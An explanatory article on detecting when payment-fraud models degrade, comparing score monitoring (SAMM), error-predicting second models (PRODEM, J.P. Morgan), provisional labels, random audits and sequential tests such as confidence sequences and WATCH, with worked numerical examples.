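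SAMM tests the ranking by removing the highest-ranked payments from the target window and recalculating the signal, then repeating this with more and more payments removed. It also removes the same numbers of payments at random, and a chart in the report plots the signal for both methods. In the two-range example, 75 of the 2,500 payments in the target window have high scores. If the top 50 payments in the ranking all have high scores, removing them leaves 25 out of 2,450, or about 1%, which matches the reference window, and the signal falls almost to zero. Removing 50 at random leaves the share near 3% and the signal almost unchanged. If the two curves look alike, the ranking has not identified the payments that caused the alarm, and the alarm may be false.

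Some inputs would make the second model useless. For example, an order number that goes up with each payment would separate the two windows perfectly, because the target window always comes after the reference window. The model would rely on that number and learn nothing about what else had changed.

SAMM therefore removes inputs that track time. In a start-up period, it takes 1,000 evenly spaced payments and measures how closely each input follows their order, using the maximal information coefficient. This coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. SAMM then shuffles each input's values about 60 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the original result is higher than all the shuffled ones, it drops the input. An input unrelated to time has about a 1 in 61 chance of being dropped, so a model with 213 inputs would lose three or four by accident.

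### One hundred reports

Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on payments from two companies. Dataset A came from an on-demand transport company in three regions, and dataset B from an online merchant in two. Each region had its own fraud model, so there were five datasets. Together they held more than 22 million payments over seven to eight months. The smallest averaged about 4,900 payments a day and the largest about 40,300.

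The researchers had no record of when something had really gone wrong, so they asked data scientists who worked with these payments every day to rate 100 reports. Of these, 52 came from alarms and 48 from quiet periods, when the signal was close to zero. Two data scientists for each region each rated ten reports, scoring from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the alarm was real and how clearly they could see a pattern in the listed payments. The researchers then revealed the chart that tests the ranking, and the data scientists rated their confidence again.

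The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the ratings in one group tend to be higher than in the other. These are the p-values:

| | All reports | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the alarm was real | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Clear pattern | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Confidence after seeing the chart | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Without the chart, the data scientists were more confident in reports from real alarms than in those from quiet periods, but the evidence for this is modest. Across all the reports, they did not see significantly clearer patterns in the alarms. Some said afterwards that they had not had time to study the payments closely. The tests also treat all the ratings as independent, although each person gave ten.

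The smallest p-value is the least informative because the chart starts at the signal's current value, which is high for an alarm and near zero for a quiet period. A data scientist could tell the two apart from the chart alone, without learning anything about the payments.

Comparing alarms with the quietest periods was also an easy test. An analyst needs to know which of several high-signal alarms came from a real problem. The experiment did not measure that, and it could not show how many attacks SAMM had missed.

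### The new model in dataset B

For dataset B, the researchers had lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile because people who knew the business expected more unusual events there. A new fraud model also replaced the merchant's old one during the test period. In the larger region, the signal jumped above 0.01, and its usual range was different from then on.

Pinto and colleagues suspect that the lower threshold caused the false alarms before the replacement. About 15% of values exceed an 85th-percentile threshold, three times as many as with the usual setting. After the replacement, the same threshold was close to the 95th percentile of the new signal, so it was about as strict as in dataset A. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by repeating the ratings with a higher threshold.

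Feedzai's patent application, also called *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2022), describes several improvements. One is to make SPEAR forget. Before it adds a new value, it multiplies every bin's count by a number slightly below 1, so that older values gradually lose influence and the threshold adapts to a new model. Another is to replace the percentile with a Tukey fence:

threshold = Q3 + k × (Q3 − Q1)

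Here Q1 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of past signals fall. If Q1 is 0.001, Q3 is 0.002 and k is 1.5, the threshold is 0.0035. A quiet month might have no signals above this threshold, whereas a threshold set at a percentile always has some above it.

The application also describes two adjustments to the moving reference window. During a long alarm, the monitor can hold the window still until the signal falls, so that the end of an attack doesn't set off a second alarm. For businesses with a strong daily rhythm, it can use the same hours on earlier days as the reference. It would then compare a coffee shop's Friday morning with earlier mornings, not with the night before. This was not necessary for the 2019 datasets.

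### What a score monitor can miss

A sale and an attack can both raise the share of high scores from 1% to 3%, and SAMM's signal is the same in both cases. A person has to read the report and look for evidence of who made the payments.

SAMM can detect some attacks that the fraud model misses. If a bot makes hundreds of payments that all score 0.02, the model lets them through, but they create a spike in the histogram at 0.02. An attack leaves no signal only if its scores are distributed like normal ones. For example, if 500 of the 2,500 payments in the target window are fraudulent but have the same mix of scores as the other 2,000, the shape of the histogram does not change and the divergence stays near zero.

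### From scores to inputs

Pinto and colleagues wrote that Feedzai would include SAMM in the next version of its fraud product. Feedzai's later work on drift shifted towards monitoring the model's inputs. The system that Conde and colleagues described in 2022 compares each input with a fixed reference from the period before monitoring began, often the data used to train the fraud model. It measures how much the input normally varied within that period and raises an alarm if the latest data differ by more. Unlike SAMM's percentile, this limit doesn't rise during a bad month, so a slow drift can eventually cross it.

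At one merchant, this system raised an alarm over a jump in card registrations that the responsible team did not know about. The system had no direct count of registrations, but several related inputs had changed. It also detected, within days, a rise in missing billing postcodes that the merchant's team had taken months to notice. In a test on public data, Conde and colleagues converted 10% of payment amounts from dollars to cents, and the system responded soon after the error began.

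Feedzai later offered customers a product called Feature Investigation, which also compares inputs with those from the training period. Feedzai reports that a large European bank found missing values and new customer behaviour within a day of using it. The bank then repaired its data feed and retrained the model. Feedzai's description of the product does not mention SAMM, so it is unclear whether customers ever used the score monitor.

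Feedzai has also tried to prevent the jump in scores that a new model causes. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts each model's scores to a fixed distribution. Suppose 1% of payments should score above 0.9, but the riskiest 1% under a new model score above 0.72. MUSE converts 0.72 to 0.9 and adjusts the other scores in the same way, without changing their order. The bank can then keep its old threshold. According to Feedzai (2026), MUSE is part of its IQ Score product, which gives banks fraud scores from shared models.

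This should make score monitoring easier, because a new model would no longer look like a change in the payments. But it could also hide an attack if the system refits the conversion to payments made during the attack. For example, if an attack doubles the share of payments scoring above 0.9 from 1% to 2%, refitting returns the share to 1%, and half of those payments drop below 0.9. As of February 2026, Feedzai updated the conversion only when it deployed something new, but Correia and colleagues planned to update it automatically whenever a monitor detected drift.

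Refitting also takes a lot of data. By Correia and colleagues' formula, it takes about 384,000 payments to set a threshold that flags 0.1% of payments, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Collecting that many would have taken nine or ten days in the largest region in the SAMM test.

### Three alarms at SentiLink

Other companies monitor scores in simpler ways. The system for rating cryptocurrency wallets described in *zScore-N* (2026) compares its scores with those from the previous release and tracks how often certain inputs are empty. SentiLink, whose fraud models score applications, checks both scores and inputs every week with PSI. *Something Went Bump in the Data* (Fantes, 2026) describes three changes that SentiLink found this way, each with a different cause.

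In June 2025, more of one partner's applications began to get middling scores. The partner had changed its form, so almost all applications now included an email address, whereas more than half had previously lacked one. The model was still catching fraud as well as before, so SentiLink kept it and chose a new reference period.

In October, many of another partner's applications scored between 500 and 600 when they would normally have scored above 700, which SentiLink counts as high risk. A bot attack caused the drop, which looked like a fall in risk. The applications combined new email addresses with unusually old phone numbers, which made each applicant look like a real person who had just opened an email account. The PSI stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, so a monitor that raised alarms only above 0.2 would have missed the attack.

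The third change was a slow fall in some applications' scores over six months. SentiLink had added new data sources, which helped the model recognise more of the doubtful applications as genuine. In the first two cases, the scores showed only that something had changed, and analysts found the cause by comparing the inputs from before and after the change.

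## Mastercard's model for predicting a fraud model's errors

A fraud model's scores can change without the model making more mistakes, so researchers at Mastercard tried to estimate the mistakes directly, before the labels arrive. Their paper, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), describes PRODEM, a system in which a second model predicts which of the fraud model's decisions are wrong. A monitor adds up these predictions and raises an alarm if the predicted results get much worse than usual.

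### Estimating performance from confidence

Prati and de Faria filled in missing labels with the fraud model's own probabilities. Garg and colleagues instead used old labelled data to set a confidence threshold, then estimated accuracy as the share of new cases above it. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

Filling in labels this way requires calibrated probabilities, but many neural networks are too confident. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output z by a number T before turning it into a probability:

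probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With z = 3, the probability is 95% if T is 1 and 82% if T is 2. Engineers choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on labelled data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) argues that one T is not enough when one class is rare, because models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Its method sets T separately for each class, which also makes it possible to estimate precision and recall. On real-world image classification, the method cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods.

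All these adjustments come from old labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that after concept drift, confidence-based estimates typically make a model look better than it is.

### A larger model that looks for mistakes

A fraud model has to be fast, and banks want to be able to explain its decisions, so companies keep it fairly simple. A monitor has more time. In PRODEM's tests, the fraud model was XGBoost with 150 trees, and the second model was a transformer, a neural network that learns which inputs to consider together. The second model receives the same inputs as the fraud model and produces two outputs: an imitation of the fraud model's raw score, and the probability that the fraud model's decision is wrong. Its training minimises

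total loss = 0.3 × imitation loss + 0.7 × error-prediction loss

The two losses train Mastercard's model to imitate the fraud model's decisions and to predict which of them are wrong. Sethi and colleagues call this reverse distillation, because in ordinary distillation a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

The second model trains on payments from a later month than the fraud model does. A fraud model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data, so its mistakes in the later month better reflect how it fails on new payments.

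Because a payment is either fraud or genuine, predicting whether the fraud model is wrong is the same as predicting the payment's true label. For example, if the fraud model flags a payment, predicting that it is wrong means predicting that the payment is genuine. The second model is therefore effectively a larger and slightly newer fraud model, and PRODEM measures how much the two disagree.

### From predicted mistakes to an alarm

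Let e(x) be the second model's probability that the decision on payment x is wrong. The monitor counts the decision as a mistake if e(x) exceeds a threshold ε, which the team sets using past data. It then calculates

- false positives (FP) = number of flagged payments with e(x) > ε
- true positives (TP) = number of flagged payments with e(x) ≤ ε
- false negatives (FN) = number of unflagged payments with e(x) > ε
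- detected fraud value = value of flagged payments with e(x) ≤ ε / value of all fraud

It compares these estimates with a baseline period and raises an alarm if any of three limits is crossed:

- detected fraud value falls below 0.75 times its baseline
- FP/TP, the number of false alerts per correct one, rises above 1.25 times its baseline
- FP rises above 1.25 times its baseline

Suppose the fraud model flagged 1,000 payments in the baseline month, and the second model predicted that 500 of those alerts were wrong. This month it predicts that 700 of 1,000 are wrong. Predicted false positives are now 1.4 times the baseline, and the ratio of false to true positives has risen from 1 to 2.3, so the monitor raises an alarm.

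The totals can be accurate even if many of the individual predictions are not. On card payments, the second model's error predictions had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.64. If the fraud model made 1,000 mistakes, the second model would find 640 of them and also mark about 330 correct decisions as mistakes, for a total of about 970. The total is close to 1,000 because the 330 wrong marks nearly offset the 360 missed mistakes. If a new kind of fraud cut recall to 0.40 and the 330 wrong marks remained, the total would fall to about 730.

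FP and FP/TP can also cross their limits when the fraud model is no worse than before. FP is a count, so it rises by 30% if the company processes 30% more payments of the same kind. FP/TP rises when fraud becomes rarer, because precision falls. For the example model in the first section, halving the fraud rate doubles FP/TP from 3.1 to 6.2.

### Nine months of payments and accounts

Sethi and colleagues used two confidential datasets from a payment network, each covering nine months at a large card issuer. One has more than 3 million card payments a month, and 0.42% of the approved ones were fraudulent. The other has about 5 million active accounts a month, of which 0.91% were fraudulent. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third month. They used the remaining six months, numbered 1 to 6, for testing.

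The researchers compared PRODEM with two measures of the fraud model's own confidence and two drift tests on its inputs. The drift tests do not predict individual mistakes, so precision and recall don't apply to them.

| Method | Precision / recall, payments | Precision / recall, accounts | Alarm month, payments | Alarm month, accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEM | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 4 | 4 |
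| Entropy of the fraud model's probabilities | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 5 | 5 |
| Fraud model's highest class probability | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 6 | 5 |
| KL divergence | – | – | 6 | 5 |
| KS test | – | – | 6 | 6 |

PRODEM raised its alarm a month before the best alternative on both datasets, but the alternatives may have been weaker than necessary. Sethi and colleagues trained the fraud model with extra weight on fraud, and give a ratio of 1:99 for the payments dataset. If each fraud counted 99 times, a payment with a real fraud risk of 8% would score about 90%, so an alert that is wrong 92% of the time would look likely to be right. Sethi and colleagues do not mention correcting these probabilities before using them as a baseline, and a calibrated baseline might have done much better.

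The KS result is also surprising. With 3 million payments in each window, a gap of about 0.13 percentage points between two distributions is significant at the 1% level the researchers used. A KS test on 20 inputs should have raised an alarm almost immediately, as it did for IBM's sales forecasts. The researchers may have tested a smaller sample or required a larger change, but they describe neither.

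The precision and recall figures combine false positives with missed fraud, which could hide a serious weakness. The example model in the first section produces 4,990 false positives and misses 400 cases of fraud. A second model could find 64% of these mistakes without finding any of the missed fraud.

### Estimates and outcomes

The true labels eventually arrived, so Sethi and colleagues could check their estimates. These are the changes from test month 1 to test month 6:

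| | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: detected fraud value | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Payments: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: detected fraud value | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM estimated the growth in false positives well. On payments, they tripled and PRODEM estimated that they had grown 2.7-fold, which is about 10% too low. The result for accounts was similar. For detected value, PRODEM correctly estimated the direction of the change but not its size. Its errors went in opposite directions on the two datasets, so no fixed correction would repair both. A bank that relied on the payments estimate would have believed that the share of fraud value it caught had fallen to 66% of its starting level, when it had actually fallen to 44%.

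Another problem with detected value is that the published formula divides by the value of all payments whose true label is fraud, and a company does not have those labels during the delay. A usable version would have to estimate the total, for example by adding the value of predicted missed fraud to that of predicted correct alerts.

The other figures suggest that this matters. On payments, estimated false positives rose by 170% but the estimated FP/TP rose by only 56%, so the estimated number of correct alerts must have risen by about 73%. If their average value stayed the same, the numerator of detected value rose too, and the estimate could have fallen by 34% only if the denominator grew about 2.6-fold. If the denominator did come from true labels, so did the fall in the estimate, and PRODEM could not have shown it at the time.

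The false positive estimates don't have this problem. They alone would have been enough for an alarm by month 6, since both were far above the limit of 1.25.

### When both models are wrong

PRODEM assumes that the chance of misjudging a payment with given inputs has not changed since the month when the second model was trained. The second model stays fixed during the test, so its estimates change only when the mix of payments changes. Many new false positives come from genuine customers whose habits have changed, and that change is visible in the inputs, which may be why the second model tracked false positives well.

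Both models can fail on new fraud. In the gift card example from the first section, the risk of a purchase rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 while its inputs stay the same. If the fraud model lets through 10,000 such purchases a month, it now misses 500 frauds instead of 20. The second model still gives each purchase a 1 in 500 chance of being a mistake, so it still predicts 20 missed frauds.

Missing and incorrect fraud labels from the training month can also mislead the second model. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), another Mastercard paper, gives a made-up example with 10,000 frauds. The network declines 4,000, nobody reports 2,000 of the rest, and 1,500 reports have not arrived by the time training starts. Another 200 get the wrong label, which leaves 2,300 correctly labelled. If a company counts every approved payment without a fraud label as genuine, the second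 model learns that approving the other 3,700 approved frauds was correct. It is then least likely to recognise the frauds that cardholders and banks also overlook.

Delayed labels make this harder. Sethi and colleagues put the delay at one to six months, but in their experiment they treat the third month's labels as available when testing begins. With a six-month delay, the last of those labels would arrive at the end of test month 6, two months after PRODEM's alarm. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays When Mitigating Distribution Drift* (2025) found that ignoring such delays overstated how well drift detectors protect a model's performance, by up to 39.86% in one industrial application.

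The experiment also cannot show how often PRODEM raises false alarms, because both fraud models got much worse over the six months and neither dataset included a long period of stable performance. A monitor that always raised an alarm in its fourth month would have had the same result. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* adds that PRODEM gives no uncertainty range for its estimates, and that monthly results are too slow for daily or weekly decisions.

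### Provisional labels at Meta

Evidence that appears soon after a payment can reveal fraud that looked ordinary when the payment was made. Stripe, for example, has used fraud reports from card networks and early dispute notices to identify fraudulent charges before the formal dispute.

Meta's models predict nonpayment, which includes customers who fail to pay for a service and payments that are later reversed. The final labels take weeks or months to arrive. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turns signals from after the transaction into provisional labels, so that its models can learn from recent payments. For example, if 80% of past payments with a certain warning sign ended in nonpayment, a payment from last week with the same sign could get a provisional label of 0.8.

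Provisional labels are less accurate than final ones but more recent. Sarig and colleagues found that the benefit of recency outweighed the loss of accuracy in offline and live tests on several of Meta's systems. On live traffic, using provisional labels produced a statistically significant rise in revenue, net of losses from nonpayment. This is stronger practical evidence than Sethi and colleagues have for PRODEM, although Meta was testing a way to train models rather than an alarm.

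This assumes that early signals still predict the final outcome as they did before. That can hold even if criminals change what they buy, because a victim may report a stolen gift card payment as quickly as any other. It fails if reporting changes. For example, if a bank starts sending warnings after every customer query, and only 40% of warned payments turn out to be fraud, provisional labels of 0.8 will make the estimated amount of fraud among them twice the actual amount.

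### J.P. Morgan's test for harmful shifts

Researchers at J.P. Morgan also use a second model to predict errors, but they designed their method to limit false alarms (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*). The second model has to rank most of the bad decisions above most of the good ones, but it doesn't have to predict the size of the errors correctly.

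They use old labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error. At most 20% of the cases above it may be ones where the real error was low, and within that limit the threshold should capture as many high-error cases as possible. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases above the threshold. In the more sensitive of their two versions, the rule simplifies to

alarm if (share above threshold now − share in the old data) > margin for chance + tolerated increase

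If the company tolerates no increase in the share and the margin is 3 points, the monitor raises an alarm when the share rises from 10% to 15%. The margin comes partly from a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid no matter how often the monitor checks.

This guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases that look error-prone but are actually fine do not become more common. A sale could violate this assumption by bringing in many unusual but honest purchases. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in about half of their experiments, and that where it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. One point is large for payments, because it is several times the share of payments that are fraudulent. Even when the assumption holds, the method can miss alarms, as it would with the 500 gift card frauds, which would stay below the threshold here as well.

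The largest test on naturally occurring changes used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the shifts that made a model worse, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of those shifts.

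Unlike Sethi and colleagues, the J.P. Morgan researchers also tested periods without change. In one experiment on health data, the first 1,300 records had no shift. Detectron, a rival method that looks for a new classifier that agrees with the model on old data but not on new data, raised a false alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs on 100 of these records. The J.P. Morgan method raised none. On 8,593 records, which included shifts, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The J.P. Morgan method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

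Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind such label-free methods are hard to check. They propose correcting the predictions with a few true labels:

error rate = predicted rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − predicted rate) on labelled cases

For example, a second model might predict errors on 3% of recent payments. On a small labelled sample, it predicts 3.5%, but the true rate is 5%. Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. The correction doesn't assume that the second model is accurate, so it could reveal the gift card fraud if the sample is large enough to include some. But the labelled payments have to be a random sample of current ones, and investigators don't choose which cards to check at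 random.

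## Estimating the error rate from randomly audited payments

A payment company can get labels by auditing payments chosen at random, whatever their fraud score, and having analysts promptly determine whether each one was fraud. Every payment has the same chance of selection, so the sample also covers payments that the fraud model scored as low risk.

Suppose a company approves 200,000 payments a day, of which 0.2%, or 400, are fraudulent. If it audits 1,000 of them at random each day, it should find about two frauds a day. Criminals then start a scam that the model scores as harmless, which adds another 400 frauds a day. The number of alerts stays the same, because the model flags none of the new payments, but the audits should now find about four frauds a day. The company can also use the audits to estimate how much fraud the model misses, and therefore its recall.

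One day's audits are too few for a reliable estimate, so the company has to combine the results of many days. With two frauds in 1,000 audits, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, so the model could have missed from 50 to 1,400 frauds.

### What audits cost

Random audits mainly use up analysts' time. At five minutes each, 1,000 audits take 83 hours, which is more than a team of ten analysts can work in a day. Worldline's investigators could check only 100 cards a day, and detection got worse when Carcillo and colleagues used five of those checks on random payments.

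The analysts also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly label just 0.2% of genuine payments as fraud, a true fraud rate of 0.2% looks like 0.4%. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the work at a large online shop. Analysts there see the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, and approve the payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. The senior colleague may phone the customer, which is much more accurate but far more expensive. About 15% of the payments these analysts reviewed were fraudulent, compared with 0.2% in the random audits above. The difference matters because reviewers may be less accurate when fraud is rarer. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues,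 2018) reports that Microsoft's reviewers had more trouble making accurate decisions when the payments they received contained less fraud.

A company can't learn from audits of approved payments whether the payments it blocked were fraud. To find out, it has to let some of them through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Booking.com, describes the usual solution, a control group of payments that the company always approves. The example model in the first section flags 6,590 of a million payments, and 1,600 of those are fraud. If the company let 1% of the flagged payments through, it would approve 66 payments, including about 16 frauds. At €100 each, the frauds would cost €1,600, partly offset by sales to the 50 genuine customers. The cost grows if criminals notice that some of their attempts succeed and try more often.

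Companies have accepted this cost. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains how adding randomness to live decisions lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next. At Microsoft, Li, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled up to 3% of the transactions in one part of the online business and approved any in the sample that the system had rejected. They then waited up to 12 weeks for chargebacks, so the results were not prompt.

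A company can audit fewer payments by selecting risky ones more often and correcting for this with importance weights. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method for company accounts, selecting transactions according to their value and an AI system's score. A variant learns to ignore the score if it is uninformative. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends a similar kind of random selection for insurance claims, because investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud.

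The reduction in audits depends on how well the score identifies missed fraud. If 80% of the missed fraud is in the riskiest tenth of approved payments, drawing 40% of the audits from that tenth gives the same precision as purely random selection with half as many audits. If only 50% of the missed fraud is there, the best split reduces the number of audits by just a fifth.

### How long it takes to detect a doubling of fraud

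Suppose fraud among approved payments doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the higher rate explains the audits than the lower one. The ratio starts at 1, and each audit multiplies it by

- 0.004 / 0.002 = 2 if the payment is fraud
- 0.996 / 0.998 ≈ 0.998 if it is genuine

If the fraud rate really is 0.4%, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of

0.004 × ln(2) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.998) ≈ 0.00077 per audit

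If the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100, its logarithm has to reach ln(100), or about 4.6. That takes about 4.6/0.00077, or 5,900 audits, which is about six days at 1,000 a day. By then the audits have found about 24 frauds instead of the expected 12. With so few frauds, the waiting time varies widely, and its standard deviation is more than four days.

The limit of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that fraud has risen, at odds that are fair if the rate is still 0.2%. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching €100. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the monitor checks the ratio, so false alarms don't build up as they do with repeated daily tests.

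However, the six-day estimate only holds if the test starts when fraud doubles. While fraud stays at 0.2%, the gambler slowly loses money, and after 30 quiet days, winning it back would take about 24 extra days. CUSUM solves this by never letting the logarithm fall below zero. But it loses the 1% guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. With the same limit and 1,000 audits a day, false alarms would come about once every seven months on average.

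Rarer fraud takes longer to measure. At the European average of about 0.015% of card payments, detecting a doubling would take about 80,000 audits, or 80 days at 1,000 audits a day. Analysts' mistakes also slow the test. If they wrongly label 0.2% of genuine payments as fraud, a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% looks like a rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, and detecting it takes about 10,600 audits instead of 5,900. A team that could audit only five random payments a day would need more than three years to complete 5,900 audits.

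### Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts

The likelihood-ratio test needs two exact fraud rates, but a company usually has only an estimate of its old error rate and may not mind a small increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. They call a shift harmful if

new error rate > old error rate + tolerance

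and treat every other shift as benign, even if the inputs have changed a lot.

The test uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for the error rate after every audit, with at most a 5% chance that any of these intervals ever misses the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one sample size, chosen in advance. Recalculating it after every audit makes the chance of at least one miss greater than 5%.

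Betting is one way to build such a sequence. Each possible fraud rate, such as 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.3%, is assigned an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if it were true. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. The monitor therefore rules out every rate whose gambler has reached €20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

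The monitor raises an alarm when

lower limit for the new error rate > upper limit for the old error rate + tolerance

For example, if the upper limit for the old rate is 0.25% and the tolerance is 0.05 percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower limit for the new rate rises above 0.30%. The J.P. Morgan monitor in the previous section adapts this approach to use predicted errors when there are no labels.

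Simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas showed why the confidence sequence is necessary. When they recalculated an ordinary limit with a 10% error rate as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. With the betting-based limit, that chance stayed within 10%.

They also tested the method on a small neural network that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them, or moved and distorted the digits slightly. Only the last change consistently triggered an alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In another test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently caused a harmful rise in errors. A test that detects any change in the images could not have separated the harmful changes from the others.

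These tolerances of 5 to 10 points are far too large for fraud that makes up 0.2% of payments. Smaller tolerances need much more data, and how much more depends heavily on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores how rare errors are, needs 2.3 million labels to get within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. A formula that accounts for the low variance of rare errors needs about 21,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas use formulas that account for variance. Their method also works when labels arrive late, although this delays the alarm.

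### WATCH and conformal martingales

A monitor can learn more from each label by measuring how surprising it is. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) does this with conformal p-values. The monitor gives each labelled payment a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's score and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). A payment with a fraud score of 0.03 has a gap of 0.97 if it was fraud and 0.03 if it was genuine. The p-value of a new payment is the share of payments, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If that is 20 out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.02. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

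The monitor then bets against this even spread. A bet on small p-values multiplies its money by

1.5 − p

so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1, and the monitor can't expect to gain. The running total is a conformal test martingale. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one.) By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold without a real change is at most 1%.

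An ordinary conformal martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in customers. WATCH reduces this problem by giving each old payment a weight:

weight ∝ how common such payments are now / how common they used to be

If students' purchases have tripled, each old student purchase gets three times the weight, so the errors that students have always caused no longer look unusual. A classifier estimates these weights by learning to tell old payments from new ones.

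A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to apply the weights. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in the inputs too extreme to correct. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second has detected nothing, WATCH diagnoses concept drift. These diagnoses could be misleading in payments, where an attack often changes both the inputs and their link to fraud. A gang using unfamiliar devices and a crowd of unfamiliar but honest customers could both be diagnosed as an extreme change in the inputs.

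Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method on three public datasets in which they created concept drift. The table gives the number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs. In the first comparison, each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the second, false alarms had to be at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

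| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 apart | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 20,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the 1% limit, but under the looser limit it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. When the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of people in the medical data, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm.

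The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition from the theorem behind the guarantee against false alarms. Prinster and colleagues found the omission when they used Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and they added the condition in the fifth version. The condition holds for the type of shift WATCH was built to test, so the omission doesn't affect the experiments.

Monitoring would be much slower for fraud than it was in these experiments, where the models predicted quantities such as medical spending and every label showed how large the error was. At a fraud rate of 0.4%, 200 audited payments contain less than one fraud on average, which is too little evidence for any method to detect a doubling.

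### When audits justify automatic decisions

In August 2026, Deng asked how many audits a company needs before it can let a fraud model approve payments without human review. The rule described earlier adds an allowance for old labels to an upper estimate of the fraud rate. Deng applied it to as many as 40 score thresholds and chose the highest one that kept the total within the limit. The model approved payments below that threshold, and analysts reviewed nearly all the rest. The tests used public data on online purchases, card payments and Bitcoin transactions, with simulated audits.

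More audits do not always mean more work. For the online purchases, with labels arriving after three days, analysts had to review these shares of all payments:

| Share of payments audited | Total share reviewed by analysts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With 5% audited, fewer payments could be approved automatically because there was too little evidence. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. For the other two datasets, the best rate was 20% when labels arrived immediately.

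On one day, for example, the company had 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraud. The upper estimate was 1.91%, just under the 2% limit. The model therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and analysts reviewed the other 490. They also audited 308 of the approved payments, for a total of 798 reviews. Later labels showed that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraud.

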